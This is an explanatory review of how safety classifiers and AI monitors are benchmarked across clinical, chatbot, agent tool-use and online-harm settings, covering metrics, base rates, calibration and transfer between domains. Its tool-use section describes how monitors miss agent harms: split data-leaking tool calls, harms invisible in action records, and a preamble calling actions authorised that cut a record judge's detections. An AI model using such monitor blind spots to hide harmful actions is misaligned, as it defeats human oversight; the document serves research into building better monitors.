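# Evaluating safety classifiers across clinical, dialogue, tool-use and online-harm settings: class-balanced benchmarks and their limits

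## What does a safety classifier decide, and how are its errors counted?

A safety classifier labels a piece of content or an action as harmful or benign. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to catch harmful requests to the model and harmful answers from it. Social-media platforms run them on posts, and developers of AI agents (language models that act by calling software tools) run them on the steps an agent takes. The operator separately decides whether to block a flagged item, send it to a human reviewer or only log it.

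A safety classifier can err by flagging something benign or by letting something harmful through. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators, points out that over-flagging silences users and overwhelms reviewers, while missed harm defeats the purpose of moderation. Researchers count both errors on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known labels, and then use the counts to predict how the classifier will behave elsewhere.

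The items come from four domains.

- **Clinical:** the item is a conversation about health, and the harm may lie in the patient's own risk, such as an intention to self-harm, or in bad advice from a health assistant, which is what the safety rubric of *PatientAgentBench* (2026) covers.
- **Dialogue:** the item is a user's message to a general-purpose chatbot, or the chatbot's answer.
- **Tool use:** the item is a run of an agent's steps, with its tool calls and their results, like the "agentic workflows" in the training data of *AprielGuard* (2025), a classifier from the software company ServiceNow.
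- **Online harm:** the item is a post or comment that one person writes for others to read, and the harm is typically hate, harassment or threats.

### Four constructions

A *moderation endpoint* is a web service that labels content sent by a developer, without giving the developer access to the model behind it. OpenAI's documentation page *Moderation* describes a free endpoint that accepts text and images and returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm.

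A *guard model* is a language model fine-tuned specifically for safety classification. Meta built one, Llama Guard, on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). It takes as input a written set of guidelines, a conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, and its first word of output is "safe" or "unsafe".

A *prompted general-purpose model* does the same job without fine-tuning. For example, Hu gives ordinary chat models an item and two options, (A) to flag it and (B) not to flag it.

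An *activation probe* is a much smaller classifier, often just a logistic regression, that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. Probes are appealing because the monitored model computes those activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

### From a score to a decision

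A classifier's label is usually based on a numerical score. A probe produces this score directly. A guard model produces words, but a score can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to the words it might have written. For example, if it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the remainder spread over words that are not labels, dividing 0.60 by the two labels' total of 0.80 gives a score of 0.75. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives scores this way for a range of guards, and *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) does much the same with the "Yes" and "No" of IBM's guard. Where a classifier has a separate score for each category of harm, Inan and colleagues take the highest as the overall score.

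The classifier then needs a *threshold*, the score above which it flags an item. The same classifier flags the item above with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.8. Each threshold produces one error rate for harmful items and another for benign items, and this pair is the classifier's *operating point*.

Methods for choosing the threshold vary a good deal. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) fixes it at 0.5 for tasks in which several labels can apply at once. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) tunes it on a development split for datasets that have one and uses one value for all the others. Kramár and colleagues pick the value that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. These weights make the value judgement visible. OpenAI leaves that judgement to the customer.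 Its documentation describes the scores as signals for the developer's own policy and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration when the company updates the model.

A prompted model that returns only a verdict has no threshold to move. Its operating point is whatever the prompt happens to produce.

### One confusion matrix

Take a test set of 100 harmful and 100 benign items, and a classifier that flags 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the benign ones. A *confusion matrix* is the table that sets the classifier's decisions against the true labels:

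| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The common metrics all come from these four cells.

- **True-positive rate**, or recall: the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 90/100 = 0.90. The *miss rate* is the rest, 0.10.
- **False-positive rate**, or false-alarm rate: the share of benign items that it flags, 10/100 = 0.10.
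- **Precision:** the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, 90/(90 + 10) = 0.90.
- **F1:** the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.90 × 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.90.
- **Macro-F1:** the average of two F1 scores, one with "harmful" as the class to find and one with "benign". The benign class also has a precision of 90/100 and a recall of 90/100, so the average is 0.90.
- **Balanced accuracy:** the average of the two classes' recalls, (0.90 + 0.90)/2 = 0.90.

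Clinical papers call the true-positive rate *sensitivity*, and they report *specificity* instead of the false-positive rate. Specificity is the share of benign (or healthy) cases that the test correctly identifies as negative. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on evaluating predictions, uses both.

It is a coincidence of the example that so many of these come to 0.90. The classes are the same size and the classifier makes equally many errors on each. Moving the threshold pulls the numbers apart. Here is the same imaginary classifier at four operating points:

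| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Low | 98 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Below every score | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The classifier in the bottom row flags everything, which makes it useless, yet its F1 is 0.67 because F1 gives no credit for benign items left alone. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy do reveal this failure. Hu includes equal numbers of benign and harmful items because the same classifier would score perfectly on a test set with only harmful ones. The high and low rows show that similar balanced accuracies can hide very different miss rates. The operating point with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 misses 40 harmful items in 100, while the one at 0.84 misses 2.

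Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, finds that two different formulas are called macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the low threshold in the table, the first gives 0.84 and the second 0.85, but Opitz cites a proof that the gap can reach 0.5. Zaratiana and colleagues describe macro-averaged F1 as the standard protocol for guard-model benchmarks, so readers comparing guards across papers should check which formula each paper used.

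### Prevalence

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are harmful. In the example it is 50%, and a test set built that way is a *class-balanced benchmark*. Other test sets are not balanced. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* includes one in which 362 of 2,853 items are harmful (13%) and another in which 233 of 359 are harmful (65%).

The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from one class alone, so the mix of classes does not affect them. Balanced accuracy is also unaffected, as Opitz shows under the name "macro recall". Precision depends on the mix because its denominator adds flagged harmful items to flagged benign ones. Both versions of F1 include precision, so they depend on the mix too. As harm becomes rarer, precision falls even if the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

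### Ranking without a threshold

All the metrics so far describe one operating point. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes the scores before anyone has set a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the imaginary classifier, joining the four operating points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.95, so the harmful item scores higher in roughly 9,500 of the 10,000 possible pairs of a harmful and a benign item.

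AUROC makes it easy to compare classifiers whose scores run on different scales. But a deployed classifier runs at one threshold, and AUROC doesn't show which one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), treats a change in AUROC as a change in ranking, and a change in the true-positive rate at the chosen threshold as a change in coverage. AUROC also averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates that no operator would accept. For strong classifiers, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) therefore reports a variant that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that spreads out the low end.

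### Calibration

A score can rank items well and still be a poor estimate of probability. *Calibration* is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Liu and colleagues leave moderation endpoints out of their calibration study because the endpoints' scores can't simply be interpreted as probabilities.

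The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, with N decisions in M bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where B_m is the set of decisions in bin m. Confidence here means confidence in the label the classifier chose, whichever label that was.

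The classifier in the confusion matrix was right on 180 of 200 items. Suppose its decisions fall into two bins. The first holds 150 decisions with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 141 were right (0.94). The second holds 50 decisions with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 39 were right (0.78). The gaps are 0.04 and 0.08, so the ECE is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.05. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the gaps do not cancel because the formula uses their absolute values.

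### What can change between test and use

A benchmark result describes how a classifier performs on the benchmark's items, judged against the benchmark's labels. Three things can differ once the classifier is in use, and an office spam filter illustrates each.

In a *prevalence shift*, the share of harmful items changes, but each kind of item still looks the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the standard example, in which a developer trains a spam filter on mail that is half spam, while only 10% of real mail is spam. Statisticians also call this label shift or prior probability shift, terms that *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats as interchangeable. *Shift Happens* (2021), which takes its classification of shifts from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), defines it formally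 as a change in the class probabilities P(Y) with no change in P(X|Y), the distribution of items within each class. A pure prevalence shift therefore leaves the true-positive and false-positive rates unchanged.

*The items look different.* Spammers stop writing long letters about inheritances and start sending one-line delivery notices with a link. The office's definition of spam has not changed, but the filter was trained on few messages like these, so its scores for them may be unpredictable. Either error rate can rise or fall.

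*The definition of harm changes.* If the office decides that newsletters, which it used to tolerate, now count as spam, the error rates change even though the messages and their scores stay the same. Suppose a stricter policy moves 20 of the 100 benign items in the confusion matrix into the harmful class, and the classifier had flagged 8 of those 20. It now catches 98 of 120 harmful items, so its true-positive rate drops from 0.90 to 0.82, and it flags 2 of 80 benign ones, so its false-positive rate drops from 0.10 to 0.025. Researchers call this *concept shift*. Some guard models allow for more than one definition of harm. Qwen3Guard, one of the guards in the *AprielGuard* comparison, has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode but not in loose mode.

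*Domain shift* here means a change in how items look or in what counts as harmful. Moving a classifier from social-media posts to chatbot conversations can cause both domain shift and prevalence shift. The text differs, as Liu and colleagues note of conversations generated by language models, and the operator's rules and the share of harmful items may differ too. A threshold that suited the posts may then give quite different error rates on the conversations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) documents this failure across domains for a detector that uses a model's activations.

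## How do clinical, dialogue, tool-use and online-harm tests differ?

The four domains define harm differently, so a sentence can be harmful in one and benign in another. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting mental-health crises, uses "I wish I were dead" as an example of passive suicidal ideation, a wish to die without a plan. A hate-speech benchmark using the definition in *Hate Speech Detection* (Zhang and Luo, 2018) would treat the same sentence as benign, because it doesn't disparage a person or group for a characteristic such as race, gender or religion. If a classifier gives the sentence a score of 0.7 and flags everything above 0.5, the flag is correct on the crisis benchmark but a false alarm on the hate-speech one.

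The two definitions can also conflict. When Byun and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on their 600 test posts, a filter for prohibited content blocked 14 of them, so the model produced no verdict on whether the writer was in danger.

### Clinical

A crisis benchmark tests whether a classifier can tell when the writer of a message is at risk. CRADLE Bench, for example, uses messages from Reddit, some from forums on suicide, self-harm, rape, domestic violence and sexual harassment, and others from broader forums such as r/depression and r/lonely. It has seven risk types and a "no crisis" label for everything else. The risk types are active suicidal ideation (the writer states an intent, a method or a preparation), passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment.

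Four mental-health professionals labelled the posts: two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral resident and a clinical social worker. Two of them labelled each post independently in the first three rounds, then one did so once the guidelines had settled. Under the guidelines, only the writer's own experience counts, so a post about a friend whose husband choked her is "no crisis". Annotators were also instructed to leave ambiguous posts unlabelled. This makes the labels cleaner, but it means that the benchmark counts flags on ambiguous posts as false alarms. Byun and colleagues warn that missing a crisis can have serious consequences and that some crises may carry a legal duty to report, so an operator may well want those posts flagged.

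A psychologist also re-examined 131 of the 600 test posts because their original labels disagreed with the outputs of GPT and Claude. This probably corrected some labeling mistakes. However, the paper reports test scores for both models, and reviewing only the labels they disagreed with is much more likely to raise those scores than to lower them.

Of the 600 test posts, 186 are "no crisis", so 69% are positive. (The paper's table puts "no crisis" at 27.8% because it divides by the 670 labels, and a post can have several.) Each crisis label is marked as ongoing or past, and 209 of the 484 crisis labels refer to past events. For a service meant to catch only ongoing crises, many of the positive posts would count as benign.

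Benchmarks also differ in which crises they include. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories. Two of them, suicidal ideation and self-harm, also appear in CRADLE Bench. The other four are acute anxiety, thoughts of hurting others, drug or alcohol problems, and dangerous risk-taking. *Between Help and Harm* therefore covers panic attacks but not reports of a violent husband, while CRADLE Bench (Byun and colleagues) covers such reports but not panic attacks. The labelling was also different. For *Between Help and Harm*, four experts labelled 206 messages, and the researchers then used the language model that agreed best with the experts to label the 2,046 messages of the test set.

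Detecting risk in a patient's message is a separate task from detecting harmful medical advice in the reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues evaluate the two separately. They first sort the messages by crisis type, then have five chatbots answer each one. A language model rates every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) under a protocol designed by domain experts. A chatbot can reply well to a desperate message or give dangerous advice in response to a calm question about drug doses, so a good score on CRADLE Bench is no evidence that a classifier can detect bad advice.

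The consequences of errors also differ. When a classifier misses a crisis, someone goes without help, while a false alarm sends a hotline number or a counsellor to someone who didn't need it. When it misses bad advice, the user may follow that advice, while a false alarm withholds a sound answer, possibly from a person in distress. *AERIC* (2026), which presents a monitor that reads a model's internal activations, describes how such false alarms can arise when a monitor is trained only to look for hazard, because it tends to flag replies that are emotionally intense but appropriate.

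### Dialogue

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *ToxicChat*, a test set of user prompts, by sampling real prompts from the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. They kept only the opening message of each conversation. They point out that people on social media tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a request that looks friendly may still be toxic. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using a separate label for jailbreaks because a jailbreak can contain mostly harmless text.

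The harmful share of ToxicChat depends on which part of it one uses. Lin and colleagues report that 7.10% of all 10,166 prompts are toxic. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* uses a ToxicChat test set that is 13% harmful (362 of 2,853). This set counts prompts with either the toxicity or the jailbreak label as harmful, and excludes prompts that no human labelled. That exclusion probably accounts for most of the difference. To save work, Lin and colleagues had scored their first 7,599 prompts with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and accepted the 4,668 lowest-scoring prompts as benign without reading them.

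Lin and colleagues evaluate on the human-labelled part only and expect the rest to make little or no difference. That seems right for recall, because the cut-off lost only 1 of 48 toxic prompts in a trial. But including the rest could roughly halve the false-positive rate without any change in the guard. Suppose a guard flags 100 of the 2,491 benign prompts in the test set, or 4.0%. The test half of the full dataset holds roughly 2,200 more prompts, nearly all of them benign and easy. If the guard flags none of those, its false-positive rate falls to 100 in about 4,700, or 2.1%.

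DiaSafety is a test set for replies whose harm depends on context. For *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected about 11,000 message-reply pairs in which every reply is safe when read alone. For example, "I think so" is harmless by itself but harmful as a reply to a racist claim. The unsafe replies fall into five kinds: insulting the user back, ignoring signs that the user is at risk, giving medical advice without being qualified, agreeing with something toxic, and voicing a biased opinion.

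Most of the pairs, like the posts in CRADLE Bench, come from Reddit, but the two benchmarks test for different things. Sun and colleagues searched forums where they expected to find unsafe replies, prompted chatbots to produce more, and used a classifier to pick likely unsafe pairs for annotation. The rate of harm in DiaSafety therefore reflects how hard they searched for it. For three of the five kinds, crowd workers labelled the pairs by a two-out-of-three vote. For medical advice and toxic agreement, a classifier helped with the labelling, and human checks of 200 samples put its accuracy above 92%.

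The domain also determines the label for medical advice. Sun and colleagues took candidates for the unsafe class from MedDialog, a dataset of medical consultations. A reply that is proper in a consultation becomes unsafe when a general-purpose chatbot gives it, because the chatbot has no professional qualification.

*AERIC* uses a DiaSafety test set of 1,094 rows and calls it balanced without giving the counts, but its results allow a rough check. A classifier that ranks items at random has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) about equal to the share of harmful items. ShieldGemma, one of the guards in the comparison, ranks the DiaSafety replies no better than chance (AUROC 0.49) and has an AUPRC of 0.47, so a little under half of the rows are probably unsafe. On *AERIC*'s other set, 550 rows of harmful and harmless advice, ShieldGemma ranks worse than chance (AUROC 0.37) but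 still has an AUPRC of 0.77. This suggests that well over half of those rows are harmful, although the paper calls this set balanced too.

Errors on prompts have somewhat different effects from errors on answers. If a guard misses a toxic prompt, the model may still refuse it, but if the guard misses a harmful answer, the user reads it. A false alarm on either keeps an ordinary user from getting an answer.

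### Tool use

A classifier for agents can judge a plan before any of it runs, a single tool call, or the record of a finished run, and this choice affects what it can detect. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that checks plans, gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends its contents to an outside address. Each call may look reasonable alone, but together they leak data. Tests of single calls can partly address this by including the history. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) evaluates its guard with a test that shows the classifier the available tools, the interaction so far and the proposed next call.

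*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was built to test agents, and researchers later used it to test classifiers. It contains 110 handwritten malicious tasks in eleven categories, from fraud to terrorism, and a separate person reviewed each one. The tasks each use two to eight tools, all simulated, so an agent that complies does no real harm. Each task has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, and its counterpart is to find the consular website and report a lost passport.

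Hossain and colleagues use a version of Andriushchenko and colleagues' benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks. These probably represent fewer distinct ideas, because the benchmark presents each base task in four variants, with more or less detail and with or without a hint. If the version includes all four variants, each set of 176 tasks comes from 44 base tasks.

AgentHarm labels tasks by their requests, which creates a problem for testing plan monitors because the two tasks in a pair often call the same tools. Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor only the list of tools, not the request, so even a good monitor often could not detect the intent. They therefore treat the benchmark as marking a limit of plan-level monitoring.

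*R-Judge* (2024) consists of finished, human-annotated records, each containing the user's instruction, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback, a safety label and a description of the risk. Hossain and colleagues count 571 records in five areas (applications, finance, smart-home devices, programming and the web) and use 564 after removing seven that had leaked. Eighty of the 571 contain only dialogue and no tool plan that their software could parse, so the benchmark partly tests dialogue as well as tool use. They do not state the harmful share, but seven extra detections raised the monitor's recall from 0.841 to 0.864, which implies about 300 harmful records, or a little over half.

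When the classifier runs before the action, a miss can do serious harm because an agent can delete files or expose credentials before a person notices. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Hossain and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to blocking a plan, 0.3 to asking the user for confirmation and 0.1 to sending the plan back for revision. A false alarm that only triggers a confirmation does fairly little harm, at least until users learn to approve requests without reading them.

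All these tests assume that the text contains the evidence. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this assumption with language models as judges. One judge read the record of the instruction, the tool calls and the agent's final message. Another had no access to the record but could use read-only tools to inspect the environment the agent left behind. Both judges ran in two environments, a file system and a browser, and an independent check confirmed the harms.

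Both judges returned a verdict on 66 confirmed harms. The record judge found 35 of them (53%), the environment judge found 60 (91%), and at least one of the two found 62 (94%). Most of the improvement therefore came from inspecting the environment, and adding the record gained only two more harms.

A text record of an agent's actions can lack the evidence of harm. Setia and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent emails a slide deck to the group the user named. The record looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which only a query of its membership would show. In one of their real test cases, an agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, and the record showed only that the agent had written a card. The record judge found 68% of the harms in the file system and 23% of those in the browser, which fits the fact that a shell command describes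 its own effect, unlike a mouse click.

The record may also contain reassurance that the agent's actions were acceptable. Setia and colleagues kept an agent's actions identical but added a preamble describing them as authorised. The record judge caught 4 of 6 harms without the preamble and 1 of 6 with it. This difference is not statistically significant with so few runs, but the environment judge caught all six in both conditions.

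The 94% excludes cases where a judge abstained, which the environment judge did on 26 of 75 browser runs. The attacks in both environments were also designed to change something in the environment, which favours a judge that inspects it. On OS-Harm, a set of 150 human-labelled computer-use runs, the record judge found 67% of harms, the environment judge 64%, and the two together 77%. In most of the harms that only the record judge caught, an agent obeyed a malicious instruction and left no trace. Combining the judges also raised false alarms from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless runs, though some of these may be genuine harms, because the human labels came from reading the records.

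A single judge given both kinds of evidence did no better than two separate judges. On OS-Harm, the single judge found 69% of harms and made about half as many tool calls per run as the environment judge (12.6 versus 24.1).

### Online harm

The main difficulty in building an online-harm test is finding enough harmful posts. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) notes that a random sample contains very little hate speech, so annotators would have to read many posts to find a few hateful ones. Most dataset builders therefore search for keywords or hashtags associated with hate. All seven Twitter datasets that Zhang and Luo compare were collected this way, and between 5.8% and 31.6% of their tweets are hateful. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of keywords, although Zhang and Luo take the imbalance to reflect the real one on Twitter.

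Test results also depend on who labels the tweets. Two of the seven datasets cover nearly the same 6,600 tweets, one labeled by amateurs and the other by experts. The amateurs marked about 18% of them as racist or sexist, and the experts about 13%. A classifier that agreed perfectly with the experts would seem to miss more than a quarter of the tweets the amateurs marked.

Keyword searches distort the hateful class and the benign class alike. Imagine a platform with 100,000 posts, of which 500 are hateful. Of those 500, 300 contain a word on the search list and 200 express hate without one. Among the benign posts, 1,200 contain a listed word, because people quote slurs, reclaim them or swear at their friends. The search returns 1,500 posts, of which 20% are hateful. Suppose a classifier relies heavily on the same words and flags the following:

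| | With a listed word (in the benchmark) | Without one (never collected) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 270 of 300 | 60 of 200 |
| Benign | 240 of 1,200 | 100 of 98,300 |

The classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 on the benchmark, compared with 0.66 and 0.003 on the whole platform. The benchmark overstates the true-positive rate because it contains no hateful posts without keywords, and it overstates the false-positive rate because all its benign posts are hard to classify. Reweighting the classes would not correct either error, because neither is caused by the share of hateful posts.

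Studies of real datasets find both distortions. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that three abuse datasets contain far more offensive posts than social media generally does, and that text search lowers the proportion of offensive posts that are truly abusive. The effect is milder when researchers search for terms that aren't inherently offensive, or start from a random sample and boost it. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes work in which the sampling method and the platform determined whether a dataset held mostly explicit abuse or mostly implicit abuse, such as stereotypes. Models trained on explicit abuse with less biased sampling did well on similar datasets, while models trained on implicit abuse with biased sampling tended to learn features that did not carry over. The HASOC overview notes that the best models on one keyword-based dataset do substantially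 worse on datasets built from other keywords.

Online-harm classifiers can leave people exposed to abuse by missing posts, or remove legitimate speech by raising false alarms. Some groups face more false alarms than others. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) finds that classifiers trained on hate speech and abusive language datasets flag tweets in language associated with Black Americans at substantially higher rates than those in language associated with white Americans. It suggests that over-sampling abusive language may be part of the cause, and cautions against using the datasets for enforcement.

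### The benchmarks side by side

The share of harmful examples varies so much between these benchmarks that their precision figures can't be compared directly. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 on every benchmark would have a precision of 0.95 on CRADLE Bench, 0.57 on the ToxicChat test set and 0.36 on the Twitter dataset with the least hate. In the table, "about" marks shares estimated from published results.

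| Benchmark | What is judged | Source of the text | Who sets the label | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADLE Bench (clinical) | A person's post, for signs of crisis | Reddit | Mental-health professionals | Someone at risk gets no help | Unneeded intervention | 69% (414 of 600) |
| ToxicChat (dialogue) | A user's first prompt | Vicuna's public demo | Four researchers | The chatbot may serve a toxic request | An ordinary user is refused | 13% (362 of 2,853) |
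| DiaSafety (dialogue) | A reply in its context | Mostly Reddit, some chatbot output | Crowd workers, partly a classifier | The user reads a harmful reply | A sound reply is withheld | About 47% of 1,094 |
| AgentHarm (tool use) | A task, or the plan that follows from it | Hand-written tasks, simulated tools | The task's writer and a reviewer | Damage before anyone notices | A legitimate task is delayed or blocked | 50% (176 of 352) |
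| R-Judge (tool use) | The record of a whole run | Agent interaction records | Human annotators | Harm goes undetected | A harmless run needs review | About 54% of 564 |
| Seven Twitter datasets (online harm) | A post | Keyword and hashtag searches | Experts or amateurs, depending on the set | Hate stays online | Legitimate speech is removed, unevenly across groups | 5.8% to 31.6% |

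## Does a classifier that works in one domain work in another?

A classifier usually keeps some of its ability to rank items in a new domain, and keeps more when the new domain resembles the old one. AUROC measures this ability independently of any threshold. However, some transfer studies report only F1, and a low F1 can result from poor ranking, a badly placed threshold or both.

### Leaving one dataset out

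A common design for testing transfer is *leave-one-distribution-out*. Researchers collect several datasets, train a classifier on all but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this for each dataset. To measure the effect of the missing data, they compare each result with that of the same kind of classifier trained on the left-out dataset's own training items.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, a study from Lexsi Labs, applies this design to the lab's own activation probe. The researchers take texts that comply with a rule and texts that violate one, and average a small Llama model's activations over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new text's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction:

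$$\hat d=\frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{\lVert \bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}\rVert},\qquad s(x)=\langle a(x),\hat d\,\rangle$$

Here a(x) is the activation at the last token of text x, and ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the average activations for compliant and violating texts. A low score indicates a likely violation.

The study uses eleven datasets. OmniCompliance contains cases under data-protection law, financial regulation and platform rules. Three sets from a benchmark called TRIDENT contain questions about finance, law and medicine, and the other seven are general safety sets. These are the AUROCs:

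| Left-out dataset | Probe | Word-count model | Probe built from the dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.846 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.898 |
| Aegis 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.833 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.780 |
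| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.864 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.810 |
| **Mean** | **0.728** | **0.728** | **0.849** |

The missing data cost the probe 0.12 on average. It still did better than directions chosen at random, which averaged 0.557. (The random directions beat 0.5 because the researchers let each of them use its best layer of the model, as they did for the probe.)

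The word-count model is a much simpler classifier that counts the words in a text, gives rare words more weight and ignores word order. Its mean equaled the probe's, but without the OmniCompliance dataset it would lead by 0.75 to 0.72. It scored higher than the probe on six of the eleven datasets. Even the largest test sets held only 160 texts, which makes an AUROC near 0.7 uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so the smaller gaps mean little.

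Some of the left-out datasets were also related to datasets used to build the probe. Aegis 2.0 is the successor to Aegis 1.0, and one research group made both PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test that left out a whole family of datasets. A probe built from the four compliance sets (OmniCompliance and TRIDENT) had a mean AUROC of 0.55 on the seven safety sets, and one built from the safety sets had a mean AUROC of 0.48 on the compliance sets.

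Both means are close to chance, but the failures differ. In the first case, all seven results lay between 0.50 and 0.60. In the second, the probe scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, 0.294 on finance and 0.314 on law, so its score on medicine must have been about 0.51. An AUROC of 0.294 is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe rated the compliant text as riskier in about 71% of pairs.

The paper concludes that transfer works within families but fails between them. Its results for every pairing of calibration and test datasets support this for TRIDENT but not for OmniCompliance. A probe built from OmniCompliance averaged 0.64 on the seven safety sets but only 0.49 on the three TRIDENT sets, which are supposed to be in the same family as OmniCompliance. Probes built from single safety sets averaged 0.74 on OmniCompliance. The name of a domain therefore seems to be a poor guide to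 whether a classifier will transfer to it.

### Can a word count solve the benchmark?

A good transfer score means less if the harmful and benign items differ in superficial ways. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests for this by training word-count models on each benchmark. When a word-count model scores highly and the probe does not clearly beat it, the paper calls the benchmark *degenerate*, meaning that a high score on it can't show that a classifier understood the text.

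Four of seven public compliance benchmarks failed this check. The word-count models reached an AUROC of 0.982 on DynaBench, 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, more than 0.90 on SafePyramid and 0.896 on OmniCompliance. For SafePyramid, the model was given only the rule, not the conversation the rule was supposed to govern. AIReg-Bench failed even though human experts labelled it, because its compliant and non-compliant documents differed in style. A fifth benchmark, CompliBench, was borderline at 0.879. FlexBench (0.802) and IFEval (0.574) passed. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer followed its instructions.

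OmniCompliance is in the failing group even though the probe scored 0.952 there when built from that dataset. The researchers had required in advance that the probe beat the best of several trivial baselines by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains, and it did so in 11. The strongest baseline, a direction for positive or negative sentiment fitted on film reviews, had a mean AUROC of 0.914, probably because descriptions of violations sound negative.

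General safety benchmarks did somewhat better, with two of seven judged degenerate. On one of these, ToxicChat, the word-count model scored 0.903 and the probe 0.884.

This check is limited because the word-count models learned from items in the same benchmark they were tested on. When the researchers instead trained one on DynaBench's separate training split, it did little better than chance on the test items. A guard trained on other data may therefore have been unable to use the shortcut. A degenerate benchmark doesn't show whether a guard uses the rule.

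### Does the verdict change with the rule?

Some guards accept a written policy along with the text to judge. In principle, an operator could move such a guard to a new domain just by writing a new policy, but only if the guard's verdict depends on what the policy says.

The Lexsi Labs probe does not work across domains. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that the probe's AUROC on OmniCompliance was 0.952 when the text included the correct rule. When the researchers deleted the rule, shuffled it or replaced it with one from another domain, rebuilding the probe each time, the AUROC was 0.955. When they kept the rule but deleted the scenario, the AUROC fell to 0.563.

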